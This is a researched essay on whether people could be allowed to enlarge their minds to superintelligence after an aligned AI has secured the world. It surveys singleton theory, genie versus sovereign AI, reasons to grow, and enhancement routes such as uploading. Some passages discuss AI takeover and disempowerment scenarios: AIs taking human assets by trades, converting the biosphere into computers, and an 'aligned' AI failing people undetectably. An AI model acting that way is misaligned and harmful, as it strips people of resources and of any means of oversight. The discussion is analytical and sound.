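# Whether humans could be allowed to become superintelligent after an aligned AI has secured the world

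## What does the question assume?

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Writers on the subject usually mean a machine, but a mind that began as a human being could also fit the definition. The question assumes that a superintelligent machine serves human interests, whereas much of the work on such machines concerns hostile or indifferent ones. It also assumes that the machine has already removed the dangers that could end civilisation or hand it to a tyrant. People live safely under its protection, and some of them ask to enlarge their own minds until they rival the machine's. The question is whether they should be allowed to do so.

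No AI that could secure the world exists yet, aligned or not, and nobody has ever enhanced a human mind to anything near superintelligence. The literature consists mostly of philosophy papers and forum essays. Their arguments rest on definitions and analogies because there are no cases to observe.

### The terms

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument for expecting one comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed humans at every such task could therefore design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Chalmers adds that this process continues only if there are no "defeaters", namely disasters, a lack of motivation, or active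 prevention. Good's reasoning seems to apply to people too. Someone enhanced beyond the human range would be better placed than anyone before them to design the next enhancement, and an AI that blocked them would be a defeater through active prevention.

Growth here means any increase in a person's mental powers well beyond the present human range, whether through biology, implants or uploading (running a computer process that reproduces how that person's brain works). Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, so by his definition a mind that only runs faster is not smarter. A faster mind still counts as growth here, because speed confers power. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) points out that a machine thinking only twice as fast as any human could outperform humans at intellectual tasks with a time limit, other things being equal.

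The question's largest assumption, made for the sake of argument, is that somebody has built an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues what humans want or what is good for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that alignment looks solvable in principle but that humans are nowhere close to solving it.

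### The secured world

A secured world is one in which no rival AI, weapon or group can destroy or seize civilisation. The overseeing AI is the aligned superintelligence that secured the world and can enforce rules there. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes versions of this idea as "One AI" solutions, in which the first superintelligent AI stops anyone from making another. The paper also grades outcomes by human well-being. At the "better now" level, civilisation carries on much as it is, with cures for diseases and slower ageing. At "infinite good", an AI maximises human values and the result is beyond anything people today could describe. A secured world might be at either level. The paper puts human augmentation in a separate class, "humans inside AI", as another way to protect the world from dangerous machines.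 The question in this report assumes that the world is already protected and that people want to become superintelligent for other reasons.

The general concept behind the secured world is the singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent singleton might go almost unnoticed from day to day, enforcing a few background conditions such as security while people pursued a great variety of aims, and so need not resemble a vast bureaucracy.

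His case for a good singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. He mentions arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, and the danger that one group gains a decisive technology and uses it to take enormous resources from everyone else. A race among people to enlarge their minds could combine the first and last of these dangers. The case against is that everything depends on one power. When an ordinary state goes bad, other states may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, but there would be no other states to do this to a bad singleton. It might also last forever. If it refused to let someone enlarge their mind, the refusal would be more final than most are now, when a patient whose country forbids a treatment can sometimes travel to one that permits it.

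Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a "transcending upload", a biological mind that has moved to a computer, become superintelligent and gone on to dominate the world. A human who became superintelligent could therefore rule the world, just as a friendly machine could. The overseeing AI keeps the world secure because no other entity can threaten it or thwart its plans. If a person became powerful enough to do so, security would depend on some further safeguard, or on good reasons to trust that person, rather than on the AI's superior strength.

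### Two kinds of aligned AI

Suppose a woman in the secured world asks to upload her mind and enlarge it a thousandfold. Who decides whether to allow it depends on what sort of aligned AI is in charge.

One sort carries out human instructions. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Seth Herd, who writes on alignment, says he thinks developers are more likely to attempt this design with their first human-level systems than to try to instil human values, partly because it leaves the builders in control. His earlier essay, *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, adds that the design avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely. The woman's request would go to the Principal, the person or group whose instructions count, and the AI would do as the Principal says. If the Principal is one man, he can approve his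 own growth and refuse everybody else's.

Herd lists several unsettled questions about Principals, including how the AI knows who they are and what it does when they are dead or missing. If authority rests with a group, it is also unsettled how the AI resolves conflicting instructions and how power passes to a successor. In a secured world, these all become questions about who may permit growth. Growth would probably make Principals harder to identify. Herd worries about telling a real Principal from increasingly sophisticated impostors, and a Principal who came back with a mind a thousand times larger would strain any test of identity. He objects more broadly that the design makes safety depend on human beings, whose instructions may be foolish, accidentally catastrophic or malicious.

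The other sort of AI, a value-aligned one, acts on its own understanding of human good. It weighs the woman's request against the effects on her and on everyone else. It might refuse something every living person wanted, or offer growth to people who had never thought of asking for it. Chalmers describes two ways of giving a machine values like ours, and each has its own hazard. A machine that values the fulfilment of human values, whatever they are, might fulfil them by changing them, for example by making people content without growth. A machine that directly values the things people value, such as scientific progress, might compete with people for them. Chalmers also mentions that designers might build an AI to value human enhancement, in which case they would have largely answered the woman's question in advance.

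The two sorts are less distinct than these descriptions suggest. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls them genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign acts autonomously to pursue possibly long-range aims. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom considers the difference small because each could more or less do the work of the other. A reader of Herd's 2025 essay asked whether one could simply instruct an obedient superintelligence to act autonomously and do the right thing. If that works, the Principal can turn a genie into something close to a sovereign with a single instruction, and the power to permit growth passes from a person to a machine. Herd hopes that people will use instruction-following as a stepping stone to value alignment, so a secured world might pass through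 both arrangements.

Present-day developers already mix the two. Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models let business customers and users adjust many behaviours but fix a few "hard constraints" that no instruction can lift. Claude must never help any person or group seize unprecedented and illegitimate control over society, or clearly and substantially undermine Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct advanced AI. It should also refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A comparable rule in an overseeing AI would stop a Principal from ordering it to enhance him into a ruler, but would still let him decide other people's requests. Anthropic's rules state what it intends for systems far weaker than an overseeing AI, so they are not evidence that a superintelligence would follow them.

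### Four places for humans

Chalmers sees four options for humans in a world with machines more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people live with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side has withdrawn into a virtual world. Chalmers expects many to find this unattractive because it would cut them off, culturally and technologically, from progress elsewhere.

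Inferiority means sharing a world with machines more capable than we are. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an optimistic version, which they trace to the economist Robin Hanson. Old people keep their property after they stop producing anything, and humanity might likewise "retire" on a small fraction of the world's wealth while AIs held the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that this would last. AIs with no use for humans might have no reason to keep them around, and much cleverer AIs could take people's assets through a series of legal trades. Both objections are much weaker in a secured world, because an aligned overseeing AI would have reason to prevent these outcomes. Chalmers's objection would still apply. He thinks that inferiority threatens to greatly diminish the significance of human lives, and that it would be much better to be the machines' peers, even if they were devoted above all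 to human happiness.

That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves through growth. Chalmers expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains in the long run.

He arrives at integration by finding the other three options worse, mainly on grounds of self-interest. He writes throughout about what "we" would become, which obscures the possibility that only some people would integrate. If a thousand people become superintelligent and the rest of humanity does not, the thousand have integration and everyone else has inferiority, both to them and to the machines.

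### Growth before the AI, or after it

Human enhancement might also come before aligned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares propose to halt the race to superintelligence, raise some researchers' intelligence a step or two above that of Einstein or John von Neumann, and give them years or decades to work out how to build an aligned AI. They reason that humans come "pre-aligned", with the same basic motives as the rest of us, and that these researchers would never have to keep their minds intact while becoming vast superintelligences. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) takes the opposite view of a more ambitious plan, which would use repeated embryo selection to breed people whose IQs might reach the 300s.

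In the secured world the order is reversed. Alignment is already solved, so humans don't need enhancement to save the world. The people asking for it also want to go much further than Yudkowsky and Soares's researchers, so reassurance about modest enhancement does not carry over to them. Yudkowsky and Soares object to haste, not to smarter-than-human minds as such. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created any.

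### Possible, desirable, safe, and who decides

Whether humans could be allowed to become superintelligent is several questions, and arguments about it often switch between them. One is whether a human can become superintelligent at all, which depends on technology and on whether the person who asked for the change would still exist after it.

Whether it is desirable for humans to become superintelligent depends on who it should be good for. Chalmers distinguishes what is good for a person and those they care about from what is good from a neutral standpoint, and such growth could easily be good in one sense but not the other.

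Whether a human could safely become superintelligent depends largely on that person's values. Chalmers expects an enhanced or emulated human to keep the basic values of the original, including flaws that are at least "imperfections that we understand well", which makes enhancing a human look less risky than building an alien mind from nothing. But he also concedes that approving of a mind's values at one level of intelligence doesn't guarantee that they will last until it reaches superintelligence. That concession matters more here, because the people in question want to become superintelligent.

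Someone who argues that people must be free to grow because life as a machine's inferior would be intolerable has inferred permission from desirability without considering safety. It is just as easy to conclude that growth must be banned because nobody could be trusted with so much power, without saying who would impose the ban or by what right. Even a proof of safety would leave open who may decide, and by what right. An AI that follows instructions could prove that the woman's enlarged mind would harm no one and still need its Principal's permission to proceed.

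## Why would people need to grow if an aligned AI already protects them?

People in a secured world don't need to grow to stay alive. The overseeing AI keeps them safe and can do almost any job better than they can. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls this "post-instrumentality", a condition in which human labour is obsolete and no practical purpose depends on human effort. He adds that human nature would by then be entirely malleable. People would therefore become able to grow at about the time they no longer needed to for any practical purpose.

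Anyone who still wants to grow must have a reason other than protection. People might dislike being surpassed by greater minds, or want experiences that a human brain can't have. They might also worry that they couldn't tell if the AI was making a mistake, or that humanity would be left with too little matter to become more than it is.

### Living in the shadow of greater minds

The Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, is a very comfortable secured world. Its citizens have nearly everything they ask for and live in perfect health for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the ships and population centres. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky argues that something is badly wrong with this arrangement. The citizens never seem to get smarter as they age, and they ask a Mind for whatever they want. Banks writes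 that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, and that its people justify their easy lives by doing good works among less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do those works better and faster, so the works can hardly justify the human lives.

He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children come to Narnia and fight the White Witch, but Aslan gathers the armies and defeats her, so the children contribute little to the victory.

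The argument is that people, with the emotions they have now, need what they do to matter, and it can't matter much if far more capable minds are at work on the same "playing field". Designers could create new people who don't mind being outclassed, but the people already alive do mind, and nobody has the right to sideline them. So the more capable minds should stay out of it while existing people grow "at some eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", meaning a rate that is good for them, and eventually decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to make.

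This conclusion has two parts, and the first could be true without the second. Yudkowsky wants the first superintelligence to be nonsentient, a powerful process with no experiences of its own, partly so that it won't displace anyone. If the overseeing AI were like that and stayed in the background, people might remain the main characters without growing. He offers little argument for growth itself. It seems obvious to him that people would want to become stronger and that the Culture's citizens ought to grow into Minds over time.

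But an AI that stays in the background may not restore people's sense of purpose. In *David Udell's Shortform*, Udell considers an AI that leaves some mathematics unexplored or some evil unresolved for humans to deal with. He thinks this would be self-defeating, because a scientific discovery isn't pioneering if the AI had to take care not to spoil it. Growth might not help either. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the Minds are hardly better off than the humans, because the Culture has too little for anybody to do. He saw a choice between dabbling in obsolete skills as a human and being "a celestial truck driver" as a Mind. A person who grew but still lagged behind the overseeing AI would be as redundant as before.

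Another reader asked what would stop one human from becoming a Mind long before everybody else. Among billions of people, someone will want to grow as fast as possible, and the rest will then be outclassed by a person instead of a machine. Yudkowsky answered that a single governing power could isolate people who grow too fast. It could also slow their subjective time so that everyone's abilities rose at a coordinated rate by an outside clock. A later commenter objected that some people would always be ahead, and those behind would know it and resent it, but that bringing everyone up to the same level would leave nobody able to stand out. This objection is difficult to answer because the argument for growth began with the harm of being outclassed, and uneven growth does the same harm to those who fall behind.

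Robin Hanson objected that the essay only reported Yudkowsky's intuitions, which many people do not share. Yudkowsky said he couldn't see what an argument about ultimate values could do besides describe the images that make a person prefer one future to another. Another reader asked why he should care, since he wouldn't be the main character anyway. Most people alive today also have almost no influence on the course of civilisation, and many of them live well. Yudkowsky's argument gives people who share his feeling a good reason to ask for growth, but it doesn't show that everyone needs it.

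### Experiences that need a larger mind

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) gives a reason to grow that does not depend on rivalry. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (staying fully healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. By this definition, someone as vigorous at 170 as at 30 is posthuman, even if they are no smarter than before. Most of the posthumans he describes are far short of superintelligence.

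He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that for most people now alive, there is at least one posthuman way of living that could be good for them to adopt. Both claims are deliberately weak. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched and that some people would do better to stay human.

Bostrom first argues from what people already want. They spend heavily on education and drink coffee to stay alert. The people with the most ability in something seem at least as keen as others to improve, so that a gifted musician works harder at music than someone with no ear for it. Bostrom suspects that money and esteem are not the only reasons. He imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, paints and instruments, and guesses that the most able would still work at least as hard as the others to improve. If every gain within the human range is worth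 having, and people at the top of it still want more, it would be odd if further gains stopped being valuable exactly where that range ends.

Bostrom's second argument is that a being with greater capacities can have more kinds of thoughts, feelings and lives than a human can. He writes in *Transhumanist Values* that our present way of being spans only "a minute subspace" of what physics allows, and asks why all the best lives should lie in that small part. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley until a sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, forests and a sea. Even before exploring, the villagers could reasonably suppose that so much land contains something of value. He also suggests that all of us may understand feelings our brains aren't equipped to experience as poorly as a child who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

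The evidence for the first line of argument is thin, as Bostrom partly acknowledges. His claim about gifted people rests on anecdotes and his own observations, and he concedes in a footnote that some people may have become good at music because they already had an unusually strong desire for it. In that case, their appetite for more is weak evidence of the ability's worth. He has better data on long life. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older, yet 64% said it would be worth living that long even if they had to watch their diet, exercise regularly and avoid alcohol, smoking and stress. Bostrom infers that people's stated wishes on such matters are unreliable, which should make us cautious about anyone who declares today that they would never want a larger mind, or that they certainly would. But a longer life doesn't require a larger mind,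 since the overseeing AI could presumably give people centuries of health without changing their intelligence.

The argument from the number of possibilities has a gap too, because a larger space of possible lives includes more bad ones as well as more good ones. The villagers can also walk home if they dislike the sea, whereas a person whose mind had grown might be unable to go back to how they were, or might no longer want to.

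Bostrom gives more attention to the objection that a good life only makes sense within a particular way of life. A clover would gain nothing by turning into a rhododendron, since a thriving clover thrives as much as any other plant. Perhaps humans likewise flourish through human relationships, roles and projects, and a posthuman life would be good only for those who were already posthuman. Bostrom answers that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend partly on what they care about, and that they can change what they do and still have a good life, as when a farmer becomes a shopkeeper. He allows that becoming posthuman might be bad overall for a man he calls Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife, when one of her central wishes is that he not do so. Bostrom treats this as a special case, but it may be fairly common, since plenty of people have partners, parents or friends who would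 not want to follow them.

*Deep Utopia* applies the same idea to a world where AI does everything. According to Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, Bostrom grants that such lives might be short of meaning but thinks they could be rich enough in other ways to make up for it. Enhanced people could engage their intellect, emotions and sense of beauty more fully than anyone can now. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of "superart" that is as far beyond present humanity as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog, and that only an altered mind could appreciate.

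The desire for richer experience is the reason to grow that the AI's help weakens least. An AI can build someone's house or cure their illness, but it can't hear a piece of music for them. Anyone who wants an experience needs a mind capable of it. It is harder to say how much the experience is worth. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh rich experience against lost meaning. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh it against danger.

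### Noticing when the AI is wrong

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, consists of seven imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with their interests. These humans do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts. People usually think of aligning an AI with humanity in the same way.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease arrives, the humans don't know what to do because their work for the ants never required science, and colony after colony collapses. In the second, the humans have more freedom and the result is worse. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants can't understand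 what an anteater farm is, but if they could, they would think this worse than having no humans at all.

In the later memoirs, humans face various restrictions. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection to them. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug. In another memoir, the anthill is sacred and nobody may alter it, so humans fill the galaxy with laboratories and defences while the ants stay on Earth, unaware that other planets exist. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at near light speed, though its members disagree.

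In most of these stories, the humans loyally do what their form of alignment requires, and the ants still lose their colonies or miss most of what the humans could have done for them. The analogy matters in a secured world, where everyone assumes the AI is aligned, because an AI could be aligned in the sense its makers intended and still serve people badly in ways they could never detect.

Conitzer assumes throughout that human brains stay roughly as they are. He sets cognitive enhancement aside and does not conclude that people should grow. That conclusion is an inference from his analogy, though a small one. The ants can't correct the humans because they can't understand what the humans are doing. An ant with a large enough mind could have asked for the antifungal, or demanded an end to the anteater farms. If the overseeing AI is to people as people are to ants, then some people would have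 to grow before any human could notice its mistakes.

The inference fails if the gap between people and the AI is smaller than that. Conitzer considers an AI that understands every subject only about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. Ordinary people could then check its work with enough time and help. He is not convinced that the gap will stay so small. Humans appeared only recently, so it would be surprising if they were already close to the limit of intelligence. They also still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics, a century after it began.

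A second difficulty comes from the Council, where Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from options they cannot comprehend, because an ant that could comprehend them would be a different sort of creature. A person who had grown enough to audit a superintelligence might also be a different sort of creature. Everyone else would have to trust her verdict on the AI, as they had trusted the AI's word before, because she too would be a superintelligence. She would be useful only if she still cared about what they cared about, and whether she would is a separate and difficult question. Even if the argument works, it supports growth only for a few trusted auditors.

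### A small share of matter

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that permanent disempowerment is the likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course. He means that humanity survives, perhaps very comfortably, but never gets more than a sliver of the matter and energy within reach. The AIs he has in mind care about people only slightly, about as much as we might care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses that we could preserve using almost none of our resources.

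He begins by arguing that goods and services are not scarce for a superintelligence, because a technologically mature AI can make any of them. In the long run, its only constraints are the amount of matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Keeping people healthy, safe and content therefore takes few resources, and even a slightly benevolent AI would do it about as well as anyone could with the resources it had set aside for them.

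However, minds run on matter, and a given quantity of matter can do only so much computation. Only so much matter can be gathered around one star, and a mind spread over several stars would have to wait years for signals to cross between its parts. If humanity's allotment is small, no person can ever grow to the level of the strongest AIs, and Nesov says that people's potential is "cut short". Long after the stars have burned out, the remaining resources will also dwindle, and a civilisation with a smaller reserve will have to shrink or stop sooner.

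Nesov considers this a real loss because it is the one deprivation that a mildly benevolent AI would have a reason to leave in place. Curing a disease would take almost none of its resources, whereas giving humanity a larger share of the universe would mean giving up a significant amount, even for a superintelligence. He also measures the loss against what humanity could have had. He estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, and no rival is currently known to be claiming them. In reply to a reader, he gave rough odds of 2% that humanity captures a significant part of this endowment, 20% that it goes extinct, and perhaps another 1% for futures that badly distort what people would have wanted. That leaves more than three-quarters for disempowerment. He gave no calculation for these figures.

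Most of the commenters who disagreed with Nesov doubted that humanity would get even the sliver:

- One called the arrangement a very fragile equilibrium. If the AIs valued people slightly less, people would die out, and if they valued them slightly more, they would share real power.
- Another pointed out that an AI in a hurry might convert the biosphere into computers without waiting until it could upload people. Nesov granted that a stingy AI might skip uploading and recreate humanity later from genetic data and Internet archives. Everyone now alive would die, but humanity would still have a future.
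- A third borrowed an analogy from Yudkowsky, in which the sunlight that Earth needs is worth a couple of dollars to a billionaire, and billionaires don't hand strangers a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a far more conspicuous cause than any individual, and that philanthropy does exist.

These objections matter a great deal for predicting what AI will do, but they are weak in a secured world, where the overseeing AI serves human interests by assumption.

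Another objection to growth still applies when an aligned AI protects people. One commenter asked why intelligent beings must always want more, when so many wisdom traditions teach moderation and detachment. Another replied that the greedy would multiply and displace the moderate unless somebody coordinated restraint globally. An overseeing AI could do that, so people who wanted little could live on little without anyone pushing them aside.

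Nesov's physics limits how far people could grow, but it doesn't show that anyone should want to reach that limit. For that he needs one of the earlier arguments, such as the claim that greater minds enjoy greater goods. The limit is also very high. If 8 billion people divided only the mass of the Sun equally, each would have about a quarter of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, while a human brain weighs less than 1.5 kilograms. Even allowing for enormous waste, that is enough for a mind far beyond the human range. A small share would still rule out equality with the strongest AIs and survival into the very distant future. An overseeing AI could cause a similar loss without any shortage of matter, by keeping the galaxies in trust and forbidding people to grow.

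### Reasons to stay as we are

People can enjoy much of what makes life good without a larger mind. Astral Codex Ten reports some examples from *Deep Utopia*. Bostrom observes that a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday may be as good as one they drank a century earlier, and that tea won't run out, whereas humanly accessible truths might. People could still climb Everest, as they do now even though a helicopter could take them up. Commenters on *Amputation of Destiny* mentioned chess, which people still play against each other long after machines surpassed them. Hammerton describes Bostrom's suggestion that, for people who want meaning as well as pleasure, loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, even if they no longer produce any of it.

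Astral Codex Ten is less sure that sport would survive. If everyone knew exactly what each set of genes and each training regime could achieve, they would know the result of a weightlifting contest in advance. The review suggests that people might retreat to places where the AI does not intervene, and even have their IQ lowered back to 100 so that they could hope and strive again. If anything, this is a reason against growth, because people who became clever enough to predict outcomes could lose the pleasures that depend on not knowing them.

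Some critics think the harm is more serious than lost pleasures. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* summarises the view of writers he calls bioconservatives, among them Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who hold that enhancement technology will undermine human dignity. They often argue for broad bans to prevent a slide towards a debased "posthuman" state. Bostrom opposes them, so they might put their view differently. A secured world would make a ban much easier to enforce, but it would also remove one common motive for enhancement, the fear of falling behind competitors.

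People could also let the AI do the work. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that when a tap breaks, we call a plumber without contemplating our self-reliance. We want some things for their own sake and others only as means, and most people are happy to leave the means to somebody else. In a secured world, people could leave medicine, defence, housing and much else to the AI. But they couldn't delegate the enjoyment of music that only a larger mind can hear, and delegation doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the AI is doing a good job. Conitzer allows that people might accept these limits. He says some of his ant stories are perhaps "not that bad", and that maybe we could settle for missing many of the opportunities the universe offers.

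The most serious reason for refusing growth is that it might endanger everybody else. Bostrom distinguishes five levels of objection to posthumanity and answers only two of them, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones and that we could not benefit by becoming posthuman. He sets aside feasibility, cost, risk and the effects on society. Even if his arguments succeed, it could still be unwise for anyone to grow. The tradeoff is especially hard in a secured world, because most of the benefit goes to the person who grows, while everyone would share the damage if that person became dangerous.

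How dangerous people could become depends on how much smarter they need to be. A woman who wants to hear more in music might be satisfied with a mind somewhat beyond the human range, which would not threaten the overseeing AI. If she wants to check the AI's reasoning, or never to be its inferior, she has to nearly match it, and by then she might be able to defeat it.

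## How could a person become a superintelligence, and what could go wrong on the way?

A person might become modestly more intelligent through changes to their existing brain, but matching the overseeing AI would probably mean giving that brain up, as Chalmers expects. Drugs, genetic changes and implants all leave a person with living neurons. Uploading would replace those neurons with a computer process that engineers could speed up, copy and rewrite. Researchers have taken only the first steps along any of these routes, and any claims about the later steps are conjecture.

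### Drugs, genes and implants

A drug is the smallest step and the easiest to undo, since its direct effects fade when the person stops taking it. Bostrom suggests guessing whether such an enhancement has a hidden drawback by asking how easily a mutation could have produced the same effect. Some memory drugs work by raising levels of acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. If extra acetylcholine only helped, our brains would probably make more of it already. The drug may therefore use up some limited capacity, or make the person forget something else.

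Yudkowsky's readers have pointed out exceptions. Evolution favoured whatever left the most children among hunter-gatherers who were often short of food, so a change that burns more energy might be worthwhile now even though it would have been harmful then. A baby's head also had to fit through its mother's pelvis, which limited the size of the brain until surgeons could perform Caesareans safely. Modest gains of this kind are probably possible, and an AI that understood the brain could find them quickly. But a drug only adjusts the neurons a person already has, and it is hard to see how that could produce a superintelligence.

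Genetic selection, which Beren Millidge describes in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, might go further. Technicians would grow eggs and sperm in the laboratory, combine them into enormous numbers of embryos and read each one's genes. They would keep those with the most variants linked to high intelligence, perhaps edit in more, and breed from them. After enough rounds, artificial wombs would carry the best embryos to term. Scientists can grow eggs and sperm in the laboratory for mice but not yet for humans, and Millidge knows of no artificial womb that has carried any animal from fertilisation to birth. He expects the method to be widely used in 15 to 30 years, and the children would then need about twenty years to grow up.

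The IQs in the 300s that Millidge mentions would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average. No such person has ever lived, so nobody can check whether genes that raise intelligence within the normal range would keep raising it beyond that range. The figure is based on the assumption that the effects of many genes simply add up, and Millidge warns against relying on it. Embryo selection also does nothing for the woman in the secured world. It produces a cleverer child, who didn't consent to the change and can't reverse it.

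An adult could become superintelligent with the help of a brain-computer interface, an implant that reads signals from neurons and may send signals back. A large enough one could connect the brain to a digital network that does part of the person's thinking. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a 2026 post on how to keep such a person's values steady, sketches a design in which the signal returns to her neurons as ordinary brain activity after every few layers of the network, then goes out again. This would let her notice what passed through the network much as she notices her own thoughts. The post acknowledges having no good answer yet on which algorithm would raise intelligence while preserving this access, because too little is known about how neurons learn.

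The hardware outside the brain could be any size, but there seems to be a tradeoff between speed and the person's ability to follow what the machine is doing. If every thought has to pass through living neurons, the whole system can't run much faster than they do. If most thoughts bypass them, the system can run faster, but she can no longer follow the machine, and her safety would depend largely on its goals. A surgeon could switch the implant off, but after she had spent twenty years thinking with it, her brain might have come to rely on it, and losing it might be like having a stroke.

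### Uploading

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. Second, after the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. Third, they build a computer model with the same wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

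With present methods, the second stage, scanning, destroys the brain. It is therefore the one step a person could never undo, because there would be no brain to return to if the model turned out badly. Even if the model turned out well, the upload might not be the same person.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The distinction matters for growth because anyone who enlarged a simulation would be enlarging an imitation of the person, and nobody could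 say how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

The simplest change to an upload is to run it on a faster computer. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought this should work without trouble, because every part of the brain speeds up in the same proportion. Another pointed out that the brain has no central clock and learns to associate events that happen within a certain interval, so a faster brain might learn badly from a world still running at normal speed. A virtual environment running at the upload's speed would solve that problem, but make it harder to socialize with people outside it. At a thousand times normal speed, a minute's wait for a reply would feel like almost seventeen hours. The person could easily slow down again, but would keep any changes she had undergone in the meantime.

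Copying is also simple in principle. A thousand copies of a good engineer could do the work of a large firm, though none of them would be smarter than the original. They would start with the same values but then have different experiences. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* advises any upload who plans to share power with her copies to first study what goes wrong in democracies. Undoing the copying would require deleting or merging the copies, and each of them might object.

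To become more intelligent, and not just faster or more numerous, a person would have to add capacity or edit how her mind works. An upload might, for instance, send multiplication to an ordinary processor instead of emulating the neurons that now do it slowly. Somebody would first have to work out how her brain represents the intention to multiply, and how to return the answer in a form her neurons can use. Larger additions, such as more cortex, would be harder to fit. These changes also alter how the parts of her brain relate to each other, so they put her character at more risk than speeding her up does.

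Uploads would have a great advantage over living brains because they could save a backup before each change, making almost every step technically reversible. Yudkowsky nevertheless describes someone who changes themselves the wrong way as being "murdered or suspended to disk" and replaced by an earlier version. A reader replied that if he were restored soon enough, he would think of it as a wasted day that he couldn't remember. Which description seems right depends on how much time is lost. Losing a day is trivial, but a person restored after ten years would lose ten years of her life, and the altered version might fight to prevent it.

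### How far brain emulation has got

The largest complete map of a nervous system is of a male fruit fly. It includes more than 166,000 neurons, some of them in the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. *Cell* published the map on 3 September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, written by two of the collaborators, calls it the largest brain map to date. A 2024 map of a female fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly's whole nervous system.

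Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Imaging a whole human brain at this level of detail would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes) of storage before compression.

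The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original map of the worm *C. elegans*, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, without allowing for the larger size of human neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years and that checking the map by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now suggests that five years and $100 million might be enough. The savings would come from swelling tissue so that light microscopes can show its fine structure, protein labels that give neurons different colours, and better tracing software.

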